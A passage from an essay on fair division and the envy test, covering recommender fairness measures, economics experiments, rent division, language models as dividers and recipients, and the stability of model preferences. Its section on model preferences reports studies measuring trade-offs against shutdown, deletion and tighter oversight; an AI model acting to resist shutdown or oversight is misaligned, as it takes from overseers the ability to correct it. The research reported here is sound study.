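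They conclude that swapping lists generally does not help a user much. They base this on the gain each user would get from the best of everyone else's lists. Averaged over users, they put it at no more than 0.0052, on a scale where ten matches out of ten count as 1. That upper limit cannot be right if they used the formulas in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026). For one method on the video data, they report that 91 per cent of users would gain more than 0.05 from somebody else's list. Each extra match is worth 0.1, so those users would gain at least 0.1 each, and the average best gain must be at least 0.09. They report 0.0003. Their figure for average envy over all pairs of users is 0.0957, which is far too high for an average that includes thousands of unsuitable lists. The numbers are consistent if the labels of the two measures were swapped.

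On that reading, Aird and colleagues are right that a list made for one person rarely attracts another person chosen at random. But on the video data, between 39 and 91 per cent of users, depending on the method, could find at least one list among more than 3,000 that beat their own. Some of this must be luck, since one of so many lists is likely to contain an extra match. As a remedy, Do and colleagues had already proposed counting a user as envious only if she would prefer more than a small fraction of the other lists.

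Rampisela and colleagues propose a new measure that, for each pair of users, multiplies the difference in how well the service does for them by how similar their past choices were. They reason that users with similar histories should get equally good recommendations, but that dissimilar users cannot expect this. The measure would detect a service that does well for one of two red users and badly for the other. In the example with a single red user, his similarity to every blue user is zero, so the total does not reflect that he has nothing he likes.

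The Gini coefficient and the gap between groups do reflect his loss, because they compare the number of liked items directly, regardless of similarity. That number is a reasonable common scale for people who each receive a list of the same length from the same service. A common scale for a human's hectares and a digital mind's running time would be much harder to defend.

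## What people and language models choose when freedom from envy conflicts with equality

A division can pass the envy test and still leave one party far behind another on a common scale, like the red user who likes none of his recommendations. Economists have asked students, paid volunteers and housemates whether they consider such divisions fair. More recently, computer scientists have given the same problems to language models, the AI systems that answer written prompts with text.

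### Divisions that are equal and divisions that are envy-free

*Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) proves with a small example that in some problems no envy-free division minimises inequality. One party values two items at 1 and 2, and the other values them at 3 and 1. If the divider hands out both items, the only envy-free division gives each party the item it likes better, which leaves them with 2 and 3. Swapping the items would leave each with 1 and lower the Gini coefficient from 0.1 to zero, but both parties would be worse off and would envy each other.

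Nobody should want the equal division here, and an efficiency requirement rules it out. It is harder to dismiss an equal division that is also efficient. Aleksandrov and colleagues imagine three people at a car hire office, who value the three available cars like this:

| | Renault | Skoda | Toyota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Bob | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carol | 18 | 1 | 8 |

No division of these cars is envy-free, because Bob and Carol both like the Renault best. The division with the least envy gives Carol the Renault, Bob the Skoda and Alice the Toyota, which are worth 18, 7 and 3 to them respectively. If Bob gets the Renault, Alice the Skoda and Carol the Toyota, everybody has a car worth 8 to them. That division is also efficient, but Carol would much rather have Bob's car. A divider has to decide whether her envy matters more than the inequality between Alice's 3 and Carol's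 18 in the first division.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also propose a "subjective" Gini index, which measures how differently each party values its own bundle and everyone else's. It works badly for parties with separate needs. If a human has all the land and a digital mind has all the compute, the index is 0.5, the highest possible for two parties, and it would be the same if the human took everything. The index counts a difference in value as inequality even when the difference arises because a party has no use for the other's bundle.

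### A questionnaire in Bonn

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, asked 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn to choose the fairest division in a series of invented problems. A table in each problem showed what every good was worth to each of two or three people. The students could give each good to one person or throw it away.

In one problem, equality conflicts directly with freedom from envy. The problem has three goods and five units of money, and a unit of money is worth as much as a unit of any good.

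| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the first person gets A, the second B and the third C, so that they have 45, 40 and 45. If the money goes to the second person, everybody has 45, but the third person envies the first, because A is worth 50 to him. If the money goes to the third person, nobody envies anybody, but they end up with 45, 40 and 50. Both divisions are efficient.

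Of the students, 223 divided the goods in this way. About 147 of them gave all the money to the second person, which favored equality. That was more than four times the number who gave it all to the third person, about 34.

Other problems gave closer results. In the table below, the envy-free division is always efficient as well.

| Problem | Equal division | Chose it | Envy-free division | Chose it |
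|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three goods and some money | 45, 45, 45 | 55% | 45, 40, 50 | 13% |
| Four goods, one person loses by leaving equality | 45, 45, 45 | 26% | 47, 48, 43 | 26% |
| Four goods, everybody gains by leaving equality | 45, 45, 45 | 33% | 48, 60, 52 | 28% |
| A similar problem, with the student as the first person | 43, 43, 43 | 30% | 60, 54, 49 | 34% |
| Six goods, everybody gains and the gaps are small | 45, 45, 45 | 9% | 52, 48, 51 | 50% |

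In the third row, a third of the students chose the equal division, although it was worse for all three people than the envy-free one. It led the envy-free division by about a dozen students, which is too few to mean much. Another 18 per cent chose a different envy-free division, which gave each person one favourite good and threw the fourth away. Together, the two envy-free divisions drew more students than the equal one.

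They may not have been trying to avoid envy, though. When students explained their choices by a procedure, it was nearly always to give each person the good he or she valued most, which tends to prevent envy as a side effect. Except for those who had taken a course on fairness, they seldom mentioned envy or efficiency. The last row is ambiguous too, because its envy-free division also has the highest total and is best for the worst-off person.

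Many students were willing to waste a good for the sake of fairness. In a problem with two people and three goods, 70 per cent threw away a good worth 5 to each person, leaving them with 49 and 48, while 23 per cent handed out everything, leaving them with 49 and 53. Throwing the good away reduced inequality and removed envy, so the results can't separate the two motives.

Another problem does distinguish between equality and freedom from envy. Two divisions both leave three people with 40, 52 and 52, but the first person envies no one in one division, while in the other he would get 55 from the second person's bundle. Of the 216 students who saw this problem, 28 per cent chose the envy-free division and 12.5 per cent chose the other. Freedom from envy seems to have mattered when equality could not decide between the divisions.

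### Bargaining for money

Questionnaire answers don't affect what people earn, so the same two economists also ran experiments in which choices did. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, had 204 people bargain by computer in pairs or groups of three. Each player could see what every bundle was worth to everyone, could send proposals and chat messages, and earned nothing in a round that ended without agreement. Players earned €9 on average.

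Pairs faced three problems whose efficient divisions included one that was almost equal but left one player envious, and one that was envy-free but unequal. In one problem, the nearly equal division gave the players 46 and 47 points, although the first player could have had 60 with the other's bundle. The envy-free division gave them 55 and 38. Of the 70 pairs that reached agreement across the three problems, 62 chose the nearly equal division and four chose the envy-free one.

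In three matching problems, where the nearly equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 70 pairs chose it and none chose the unequal division that caused envy. Four pairs had chosen the unequal division when it was envy-free, and from this difference Herreiner and Puppe conclude that freedom from envy has a small effect of its own (p = 0.042). An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the evidence for this effect is weak. The evidence that pairs put equality first is very strong.

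The groups of three had goods and money to divide. In one problem, the obvious division of the goods gave each player 45 points, and money worth five more points had to go to one of them. Before the money was handed out, only the third player envied another. Six groups gave the money to him, six to the second player and four to the first, so even where some inequality was unavoidable, removing envy was no more popular than giving the money to the second player.

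In a similar problem, two envy-free divisions gave the players the same earnings. Eleven groups chose the one where the money went to the player with the least valuable good, and four chose the one where it went to one of three players who were already equal. The players may have cared about how the inequality arose as well as how large it was.

### Housemates who share the rent

Experimenters had assigned these players their tastes. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) studied people with their own tastes, the users of Spliddit, a not-for-profit website that helps housemates divide rooms and rent. Each housemate enters how much each room is worth to them, and the site assigns the rooms and sets prices so that nobody would rather have another room at its price. At least one such set of prices always exists, and there are usually many.

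Suppose three rooms cost $3 in total, and each housemate values one room at $3 and the other two at nothing, with no two wanting the same room. One housemate could pay the whole $3 for the room he wants while the other two pay nothing for theirs. He wouldn't envy them, because a free room he has no use for is no better to him than a room he values at $3 and pays $3 for. Any split of the rent passes the envy test as long as no price is negative. The housemates are like humans and digital minds with separate needs, except that they share one bill, which makes the unfairness obvious.

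Gal and colleagues propose choosing the envy-free prices that make the smallest gain to any housemate as large as possible, where a housemate's gain is what the room is worth to them minus what they pay for it. They prove that these prices also minimise the gap between the largest and smallest gains among all envy-free prices. On real cases from the website with two to four housemates, the method reduced that gap by an average of 9 per cent of the total rent, compared with an arbitrary envy-free solution, and raised the smallest gain by 4 per cent of the rent.

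They then invited 344 users to compare the two solutions for their own homes, and 46 took part. One user, whom they call Hugo, was to pay $2,382 for a room and gain $21, while his housemates would gain $825 and $186. He wrote that he seemed to be overpaying. Under the proposed method, each of the three would gain $344. Participants rated each solution from 1 to 5, once for their own share and once for its fairness to the others. The proposed method scored significantly higher on both.

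Only 13 per cent of those invited answered, and some may have preferred the new prices because they would pay less themselves. Self-interest explains the second rating less well, since the total rent is fixed and a lower rent for one housemate means a higher rent for another. Participants preferred solutions with smaller gaps, but every solution in this study passed the envy test, so they did not have to choose between equality and freedom from envy.

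### Language models as dividers

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave the Bonn problems to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They adapted the students' instructions, put one problem in each prompt and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

The models rarely produced the equal division unless it was also envy-free. In the two problems where 26 and 33 per cent of the students had chosen an equal division that left somebody envious, the models often gave an envy-free division and almost never the equal one. Across all the problems, 51 per cent of Claude's answers were envy-free, compared with 44 per cent of the students'. Claude usually did this by giving each person their favourite good and, if necessary, discarding the rest. When there was money to divide, only GPT-4o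 used it much to reduce inequality or envy.

This could mean that the models cared less about equality than the students did, or that they were worse at finding equal divisions. Giving everyone their favourite good takes one step, while finding bundles worth exactly 45 to each of three people means trying many combinations. Hosseini and Khanna found evidence for the second explanation when they listed several divisions and asked which was fairest, because GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose equal ones. Researchers who only ask models to construct a division may therefore mistake difficulty with arithmetic for a view about fairness.

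The models tended to maximise the total value unless the prompt asked for fairness. All four changed their answers when the prompt made the model one of the recipients. The Bonn students' answers did not change significantly when they were put in that position, although the envy-free division would have given them the largest share.

### Language models as recipients

In a later study, the models judged shares that were their own within a fictional story. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used questions that 150 people had already answered. Each question makes the reader one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, gives a dollar value for each item and lists the items the reader receives. Some versions ask whether the share is acceptable. Others apply the envy test by asking whether the reader would like to keep the share or swap with another pirate.

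People gave very different answers to the two questions. The table gives the percentage who found the share acceptable, or who kept it when they could swap, for the human participants and three of the models.

| | Found the share acceptable | Kept it when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4-14B | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30 | 26 |

Different people answered each question, but if the two groups were alike, at least four in ten people would have accepted a share that they would also have liked to swap. Some of those swaps were generous, since a substantial fraction of people swapped when it helped another pirate at their own expense. Still, many people seem to distinguish preferring someone else's share from thinking their own unfair. If so, a failed envy test is weaker evidence of unfairness than Dworkin thought, at least by the standards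 of the people concerned.

Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, and all other ordinary shares less often. When a share met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one item, people accepted it about half the time and the most advanced models almost never did. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, every model took it in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Most models never made a generous swap.

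Overall, the models' answers matched those of the corresponding person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Random guessing would match half of the yes-or-no answers. Larger and newer models did no better. Phi-4, one of the smallest, matched most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, reached 61 per cent. Agreement was highest on very small and very large shares, about which people also agreed with one another. Han and colleagues trained two smaller models on the human answers, but the gains were uneven and came mainly from giving the most common answer.

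The standard that language models applied depended largely on the question, so their use of the envy test does not show that they believe in it. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When the prompt revealed the other pirates' values and asked whether the share was acceptable, 56 to 95 per cent of the reasoning relied on the envy test. When the prompt offered a swap and the share was not envy-free, most of the reasoning considered only the model's own payoff. When the model could see only its own bundle, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total value. Whoever writes the question for an automated divider may therefore be choosing the standard without realising it.

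### Choosing without a common scale

In all these studies the parties' gains are in points or money, so anyone can see who has more, and equality is an easy standard to apply. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that the laboratory encourages such comparisons, which are much harder in ordinary life, and that freedom from envy might matter more when people know less about each other's payoffs.

In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) report an experiment in which 192 people bargained in pairs, some of them in the same sessions as the earlier experiments. Some pairs saw what each bundle was worth to both players, while others saw only how each player ranked the bundles. The pairs with only rankings still compared their outcomes, using ranks in place of values. They looked for divisions where, for example, both players got their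 seventh-best bundle.

Players held less firmly to equal ranks than to equal money. When they could see the values, 22 of 43 pairs chose 45 points each, although another division would have given them 46 and 75. In a comparable problem where they saw rankings but not values, only two of 24 pairs kept to equal ranks when both players could do better. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that people accept unequal ranks because the difference in money might be small.

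A human and a digital mind could also rank their possible bundles, but the ranks would depend on how the divider cut up the goods. Suppose the divider offers land in 100 one-hectare lots and compute in two blocks of 50 units. A human with half the land is then 50 steps below her best outcome, and a digital mind with half the compute is one step below its own. If the divider cut the compute into 100 lots instead, both would be 50 steps below their best outcomes. The players in Bonn did not have this problem because both ranked the same 16 bundles of the same four goods.

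So these experiments don't tell us what people would think of giving each human 10 hectares and each digital mind 0.1 units of compute. They are more relevant to dividing a common input such as energy or money, though they suggest that equal amounts would not be enough. The Bonn students gave the spare money to the person with the least because they wanted to equalise how well off people were. Doing the same for a human and a digital mind that get different amounts out of each unit of energy would again raise the question of how to compare their lives.

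When a language model divides goods among three imaginary people, its answer is evidence of how it would act as a divider, not of whether it has interests that a division could harm. The pirate questions made the model a recipient, but the researchers made up its values and it never received treasure. A model that refuses a pirate's share may have no preference about its own running time, and finding out would take choices with consequences for the model itself.

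## A mind with no view of the other's bundle

Even if a language model had preferences about its own running time, the envy test would also require it to have a view of what the human got. If a divider asks whether it would rather have the human's farm, the model may say no or give no clear answer, and in both cases it does not prefer the farm.

### Three reasons for not preferring another's bundle

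Suppose a human has a farm of 10 hectares and a digital mind has 0.1 units of compute.

The farm may be useless to the digital mind, which then judges its own compute better. This supports a pass, although a trivial one.

Or the digital mind may not know what having the farm would be like. Perhaps nobody has told it that a river runs through the land and could drive a turbine to power its chips. It does not want the farm now, but it might want it very much if it knew about the river.

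A digital mind may also know all the facts and still be unable to rank the two bundles. Suppose it would enjoy looking after an orchard through cameras and robots, and would also like to run for longer. Its values may not determine how much running time an orchard is worth.

A divider can tell whether a mind has no view of the other's bundle or finds the two bundles equally good by making one of them slightly better. A mind that is indifferent between the farm and its compute should prefer the farm once a hectare is added, so if it still has no preference, it was not indifferent.

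More facts would help a mind that has not heard about the river, but not one that cannot compare orchards with running time. Neither mind has judged its own bundle to be at least as good as the farm, so its lack of a preference does not show that the division passes the envy test.

### What the two wordings do with a missing ranking

The notation x ≽ y means that the digital mind judges x at least as good as y, and x ≻ y means that it prefers x, so that x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not. Its preferences are complete if, for any two bundles, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. If it ranks amounts of compute by size but has no ranking between the farm F and any amount c, then neither F ≽ c nor c ≽ F holds, and its preferences are incomplete. A digital mind holding c passes the weaker wording of the envy test, that nobody prefers another's bundle, because F ≻ c is false. It fails the stronger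 wording, that everybody judges their own bundle at least as good as anyone else's, because c ≽ F is also false.

Neither result depends on c. The digital mind passes the weaker version of the test even with a thousandth of a unit of compute, and it fails the stronger version even with all of the compute.

The wordings also lead to very different divisions. Take 100 hectares of land and 100 units of compute, one human who wants only land, and a digital mind that likes having more of either good but cannot trade one off against the other. On the stronger wording, the two must have equal amounts of land, even if land matters very little to the digital mind, because the human would envy it if she had less and it would fail the test if it had less. On the weaker wording, the digital mind's side of the test requires only no-domination, so the human could take all the land and leave it one unit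 of compute, with the other 99 units idle.

Gaps in a ranking can be narrower than this. Suppose the digital mind would refuse to give up 10 units or more for the farm, would gladly give up 1 unit or less, and has no view about the amounts in between. With 12 units it passes the test under both wordings, and with half a unit it fails under both. With 4 units the wordings give different results, and the divider learns nothing by choosing one of them. Recording that the test has no result would be more accurate.

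### When only the divider lacks the ranking

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which the divider has incomplete information about what people want. Since 20 goods can make more than a million bundles, it is easier to have people rank the individual goods than every bundle. Their rankings settle some comparisons between bundles and leave others open. In *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, Bouveret, Endriss and Lang call a division possibly envy-free if it is envy-free under at least one way of filling in the missing comparisons, and necessarily envy-free if it is envy-free under every way.

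In their example, one person ranks four goods a, b, c, d from best to worst, and another ranks them d, c, b, a. If the first gets a and b and the second gets c and d, neither can envy the other, whatever the exact values. If the first gets a and d and the second gets b and c, envy depends on the exact values. Suppose the first person values the four goods at 10, 3, 2 and 1. Her bundle is worth 11 to her and her neighbour's is worth 5, so she feels no envy. If she values them at 10, 9, 8 and 1, her bundle is still worth 11, but her neighbour's is worth 17, so she envies her neighbour.

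Bouveret and colleagues prove that these two properties match the two wordings. A division is possibly envy-free exactly when no known comparison puts someone else's bundle above a person's own, and necessarily envy-free exactly when the known comparisons put each person's own bundle above all the others. Possible envy-freeness is much easier to achieve. With n people, m goods and k different favourites among them, all the goods can be divided in a possibly envy-free way if and only if m is at least 2n − k. Four people with two favourites between them therefore need at least six goods. A necessarily envy-free division of all the goods requires everyone to have a different favourite, and even then it may not exist.

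The mathematics carries over to a digital mind with gaps in its ranking, but the interpretation does not always. Bouveret and colleagues assume that each person has a complete ranking of bundles, although it may be unknown "even to the agents themselves". The gaps are therefore in what the divider knows, and asking more questions would narrow them. This fits the digital mind that has not heard about the river, if learning the facts would give it a ranking, but not a mind that has no ranking to discover.

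The difference matters for a step in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013). When a person's bundle and a neighbour's are incomparable, the paper assumes the person prefers their own. That is legitimate if the question is whether some consistent ranking would avoid envy. But if a digital mind has no ranking, the divider could just as well assume it prefers the neighbour's bundle, so passing the test this way reflects the divider's choice.

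Aziz and colleagues also show that comparing bundles one at a time can mislead. In one example, a person likes A best, then B, C and D, and has one of each. One neighbour has three As and another has five Bs. Her ranking of the goods does not put either neighbour's bundle above hers, so she passes on the weaker wording. But she avoids envying the first neighbour only if A is worth less than one and a half times as much to her as B, and the second only if A is worth more than twice as much, so she would envy one of them whatever values she settled on. A digital mind might likewise have no preference for any single neighbour's bundle, even though every way of completing its ranking would leave it envious.

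### People who cannot apply the test

Some humans have no view of other people's bundles either. A newborn likes warmth and milk but does not rank her cot against a banker's savings. McMahan (1996) writes about people with severe congenital cognitive disabilities, and some of them may never be able to make such a comparison. On the weaker wording of the envy test, someone with no view of what others have would pass even if she were given almost nothing, yet hardly anybody would conclude that she had an equal share.

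If an infant cannot judge the other's bundle, one can ask what the adult she becomes would say about it. This is reasonable because children develop fairly predictably, although their upbringing influences the answer. It does not help with someone who will never be able to judge, and it is less reliable for a digital mind, because its developers could decide what it grew into.

Another repair is to let a guardian judge for her. The guardian can go by any likes and dislikes she has that bear on the two bundles. Where those don't settle the question, the guardian has to use some general idea of what is good for people, which is the kind of outside measure that Parr rejects. Such a measure works tolerably well for humans because a guardian shares most of the ward's basic needs and knows what cold and hunger are like. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a digital mind. Its guardian would also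 probably be the company that runs it, which has its own uses for the compute.

Dworkin proposed using hypothetical insurance to compensate for disability. Nobody can buy a policy against having been born blind, since it would cost more than the care it paid for. According to Pomona College's notes, he instead asks how much cover the average member of society would have bought if no one knew who had the condition. The state then collects the premiums and pays the benefits. Begon (2021), in *Disadvantage, disagreement, and disability*, points out that this bases compensation on what the average person would insure against, not on the individual's preferences. It can therefore cover people who are unable to choose a policy.

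But insurance probably does not show that there is no envy. On one reading of Dworkin, a disabled person's bundle includes the insurance she would have chosen, so she does not envy anyone. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* reports this reading but asks how a choice someone never made could show that they would not in fact swap bundles. The objection is even stronger for someone who could never have made any choice. Insurance may be a good reason to help someone, but it is not evidence of what they prefer.

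The average member is also hard to identify in a mixed population. With 10 humans and 1,000 digital minds, the typical buyer is a digital mind, who would insure against losing compute but has no reason to insure against hunger. If the buyers did not know which kind of mind they would be, they would have to rank a lost harvest against lost running time, and they have no such ranking.

### Whether a person's own view settles it

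Dworkin held that the state should treat a condition as a disadvantage only if the person who has it sees it that way. The philosopher Andrew Williams named this requirement the continuity test and illustrated it with two deaf people. Dan thinks hearing is overrated and values belonging to a deaf community. Ella regrets being deaf and would gladly give up the benefits of that community to hear. The test entitles Ella to help but not Dan. Dworkin thought it would be "perversely paternalistic" to insist that Dan was disadvantaged, but expected that in practice Dan would get the same help, because tailoring it to each person's convictions would cost too much.

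Begon would replace regret in the continuity test with each person's judgement of whether they lack something everybody is entitled to, such as education, work or adequate means of communication. If Ella regrets only that she cannot hear music, she has no better claim to help than a tone-deaf person with the same regret. Under Begon's version, some deaf people would qualify and others would not, and deaf people would also have a say in what counts as adequate.

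A digital mind could answer Begon's question without ranking a farm, for instance by saying whether it has enough compute to keep running. But someone would first have to list the entitlements, and the existing lists are for humans. Begon's method also lets people refuse entitlements, but not add to the list on their own.

Begon cites Lazenby, Arneson and Slavny for versions of the objection that people are often wrong about their own disadvantage. Lazenby distinguishes mistakes about facts, in reasoning, in applying one's judgement and about values. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example from 1944, after the Bengal famine, when 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition. The widows seem to have judged their health against what they expected.

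Parr replies that a person's values should decide whether she is worse off, not the judgement she happens to make. If a woman values her independence and has not noticed that her husband controls all her money, her own values imply that she is worse off than her neighbour. Dworkin similarly relied on judgements that people would stand by if better informed. This approach corrects mistakes about facts, reasoning and application, but not values that oppression has distorted. Begon imagines a deaf woman who believes that deaf people should not have equal access to education. Making her views more consistent would only lead her to apply that belief more thoroughly. Begon accepts that people may make such mistakes, as long as the opportunities remain open to them. According to Begon, Parr also accepts the result when injustice has distorted the values themselves.

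Lazenby objects that the more we idealise a person's preferences, the less she will recognise the result as her own view. Begon replies that if a deaf woman who wrongly thinks employers treat her fairly knew the facts, she would agree that she was disadvantaged. This reply is convincing where a person's values already point to an answer.

Going by values instead of judgements would also help the digital mind that has not heard about the river. It cannot help a mind whose values do not settle how orchards compare with running time, because that mind has made no mistake that better information could correct. And if a digital mind's makers gave it a low opinion of its own claims, Parr's reply would not correct that opinion.

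### Whether language models have stable preferences

All these repairs assume that the digital mind has preferences to consult. Researchers have tried to find out whether today's language models have preferences that stay the same from one question to the next. Stable preferences would not show that a model has interests, but without them nobody could use its answers in an envy test.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models many choices between two described outcomes and fitted a scale of values to the answers. They reported that the models' preferences were coherent, and more so in larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested this by varying the outcomes, since a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote three worse and three better versions of 100 of the original outcomes, then had each model compare all seven versions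 with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over one fixed outcome. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
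| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most consistent. The standard is strict, since a dip from 50 to 48 per cent is enough to fail, but it lets a flat curve pass. A model that always chose the fixed statement, however good the alternative became, would get a perfect score. AI models also wrote the versions and checked their order, with some human review, so a model can fail because its ranking of the versions differs from theirs.

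*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) is closer to the question of compute. It describes trade-offs in which the drawback for the model was, for example, fewer processors, shutdown, deletion or tighter oversight, at varying intensities. Hung's *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which cites the study as Mikaelson and colleagues, reports that 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category tested showed coherent preferences and 54.2 per cent showed none.

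These researchers used different models, outcomes and questions, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the format of the question. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and a cut in compute, in five formats. The first asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and the second asked at what rate it would trade one outcome for another. The third and fourth offered the model points and recorded how bad a stated penalty had to be before it stopped collecting them, with the penalty given in numbers in one format and in words in the other. The fifth asked the model to predict its own choice.

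Of the variation between models, 87.6 per cent depended on the format and would not survive a change of format. Part of that figure comes from the method, which can give up to about 36 per cent on simulated data with no format effect. Even averaged over the five formats, a model's ranking of the outcomes had a reliability of 0.348, where 1 is perfect. Hung estimates that reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats.

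The 87.6 per cent figure concerns differences between models, so it would not reflect a ranking that all of them shared. It also rests on only five models, since the other three gave too few answers that Hung could score. He wrote the paper for a research sprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the work yet. But the main result held when he left out any single format or model.

Hung also describes work by Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who found that the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47 when the deployment setting changed. A change that large could easily reverse the result of an envy test. Suppose a system with 15 units of compute values a hectare at 10 units in one setting and at 24.7 in another. It would envy a human with one hectare only in the second setting, although neither had gained or lost anything.

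Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, offer some evidence on the other side. In their first experiment, the models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behavior. But in the second, no model gave stable answers when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured the models' welfare at all.

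People are inconsistent too. The volunteers who judged pirates' treasure gave very different answers depending on whether they could accept a share or swap it. This doesn't show that they lack interests, because we have plenty of other evidence that they have them. But a language model's answers and choices are most of the evidence available about whether it has interests.

### Asking a system about its share

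Developers already ask models what they want. According to Hung, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to questioning each model before retiring it, publishing the answers and keeping the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can also end distressing conversations. These precautions take fairly few resources and make sense even if the answers are unreliable. Using the same answers to decide how much compute a system gets would require much better evidence. Anthropic also publishes welfare assessments of its models, but Hung's comparison can't be used to check them because Claude was one of the three models he had to leave out.

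Most of these experiments could not detect a missing ranking. A model that has to name one of two outcomes will name one whether or not it has a ranking, and fitting a scale of values to its choices then puts every outcome in order. A model that names each outcome half the time may be indifferent or may have no view. Models gave a usable answer 71.9 per cent of the time when Hung asked for an exchange rate, compared with 92.3 per cent when he graded the cost in words. Some unusable answers might mean that the model had no rate to give, but others could be refusals that its developers had trained into it.

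A divider who wanted to ask a system whether it envied a human would have to let it say that it had no view, and would have to ask in several formats and wordings. If its answers changed with the wording, they would be no evidence either way. If they were stable, she could use them to separate the three reasons:

1. Make the farm larger. If the system prefers its own compute to a farm of any size, and it understands what it could do with one, the farm is useless to it.
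2. Tell it more about the farm. If its answer changes and stays changed, it lacked information.
3. If it still has no view, improve the farm slightly. If that doesn't produce a preference, the system has no ranking.

When there is no stable answer, recording a pass would leave the system with whatever share the divider chose, while recording a failure would hold up the division on behalf of something that may have no interests. The divider could still look at facts that do not depend on the answers, such as who controlled the energy before anyone turned it into food and compute, or whether the parties started with equal budgets.

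Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers could use a measure like theirs as a reward to make models more coherent. Such training might give a model stable answers about farms and compute where it previously had none. But consistency alone would not determine which answers the model learned, since it could consistently prefer either the farm or its compute. A developer that wanted the compute for other purposes would have a reason to train the model to be content with a small share.

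## Swapping whole lives

A party risks nothing by saying that it would swap with somebody else. Classical Athens had a legal procedure that made such a claim risky, because a man who said that another was richer had to be ready to exchange all his property for the other man's.

### Exchanging estates in Athens

Rich Athenians paid directly for some public services, mainly festivals and the fleet. They called these duties liturgies. When nobody volunteered for one, magistrates assigned it to the man they thought best able to afford it, out of several hundred who were eligible. A man who thought they had chosen wrongly could respond with an antidosis. The political theorist Alexandru Volacu describes the procedure in Justice Everywhere's *Envy and Fair Burden-Sharing*, following the historian Matthew Christ:

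1. The man challenged someone he thought richer to take over the liturgy. If the other agreed, the matter ended there.
2. If the other refused, the challenger could offer to exchange all their property. If the other accepted, the challenger paid for the liturgy out of his new estate.
3. If the other refused this too, or the exchange ran into trouble, a jury could give the liturgy to whichever man it thought wealthier.

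Historians have no direct evidence of an exchange, but a speech by Lysias clearly refers to one.

Suppose the first man has 60,000 drachmas, the second has 63,000, and the liturgy costs 6,000. The first man would have 54,000 left if he paid for the liturgy from his own estate and 57,000 if they exchanged estates first, so he gains by challenging. The second man would have 57,000 if he took over the liturgy and 60,000 if he exchanged, so he exchanges. If the second man had only 50,000, he would also exchange, leaving the challenger with 44,000. If he had 80,000, he would pay for the liturgy and keep his estate.

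In the Justice Everywhere article, Volacu argues that an accepted exchange meets the envy test, because neither man then prefers what the other has. That does not follow if the two men agree on what property is worth. In the example, the first man ends up with 57,000 and the second with 60,000, so the first prefers the second's bundle. His offer showed only that he preferred the other estate with the liturgy to his own estate with the liturgy. Volacu is more convincing when he says that the procedure shared out a particular burden and did not measure overall equality.

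The procedure worked because either man could live off the other's estate. A human with a farm could hardly use the procedure against a digital mind with a rack of chips. Neither would want the exchange, so their dispute would go straight to the jury. The jury would have to decide who was wealthier, using the kind of outside measure that the envy test is supposed to replace. Even when two Athenians did exchange estates, each kept his own body, skills and remaining years.

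### Work and talent

Dworkin's survivors also keep their bodies and skills. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the auction would meet the envy test at first but would probably fail it later, because some people are less able to produce what others will pay for.

People's resources differ partly because of their choices. If one survivor works long days in her field while another goes fishing, she will have more grain than he has by the autumn. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, points out that Dworkin's test applies over time, so the fisherman envies her only if he would take her grain along with the work she did to grow it. In Pomona College's notes, the bundle includes job, leisure and earnings, so wanting a neighbour's pay without her job is not envy.

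This doesn't remove all the envy. In a recession, some people have jobs while others who are just as keen to work do not. Differences in talent cause more lasting envy. In Dworkin's example, Adrian can farm far more productively than Claude with the same effort. Claude would gladly work Adrian's hours for Adrian's harvest, but he would produce much less in that time.

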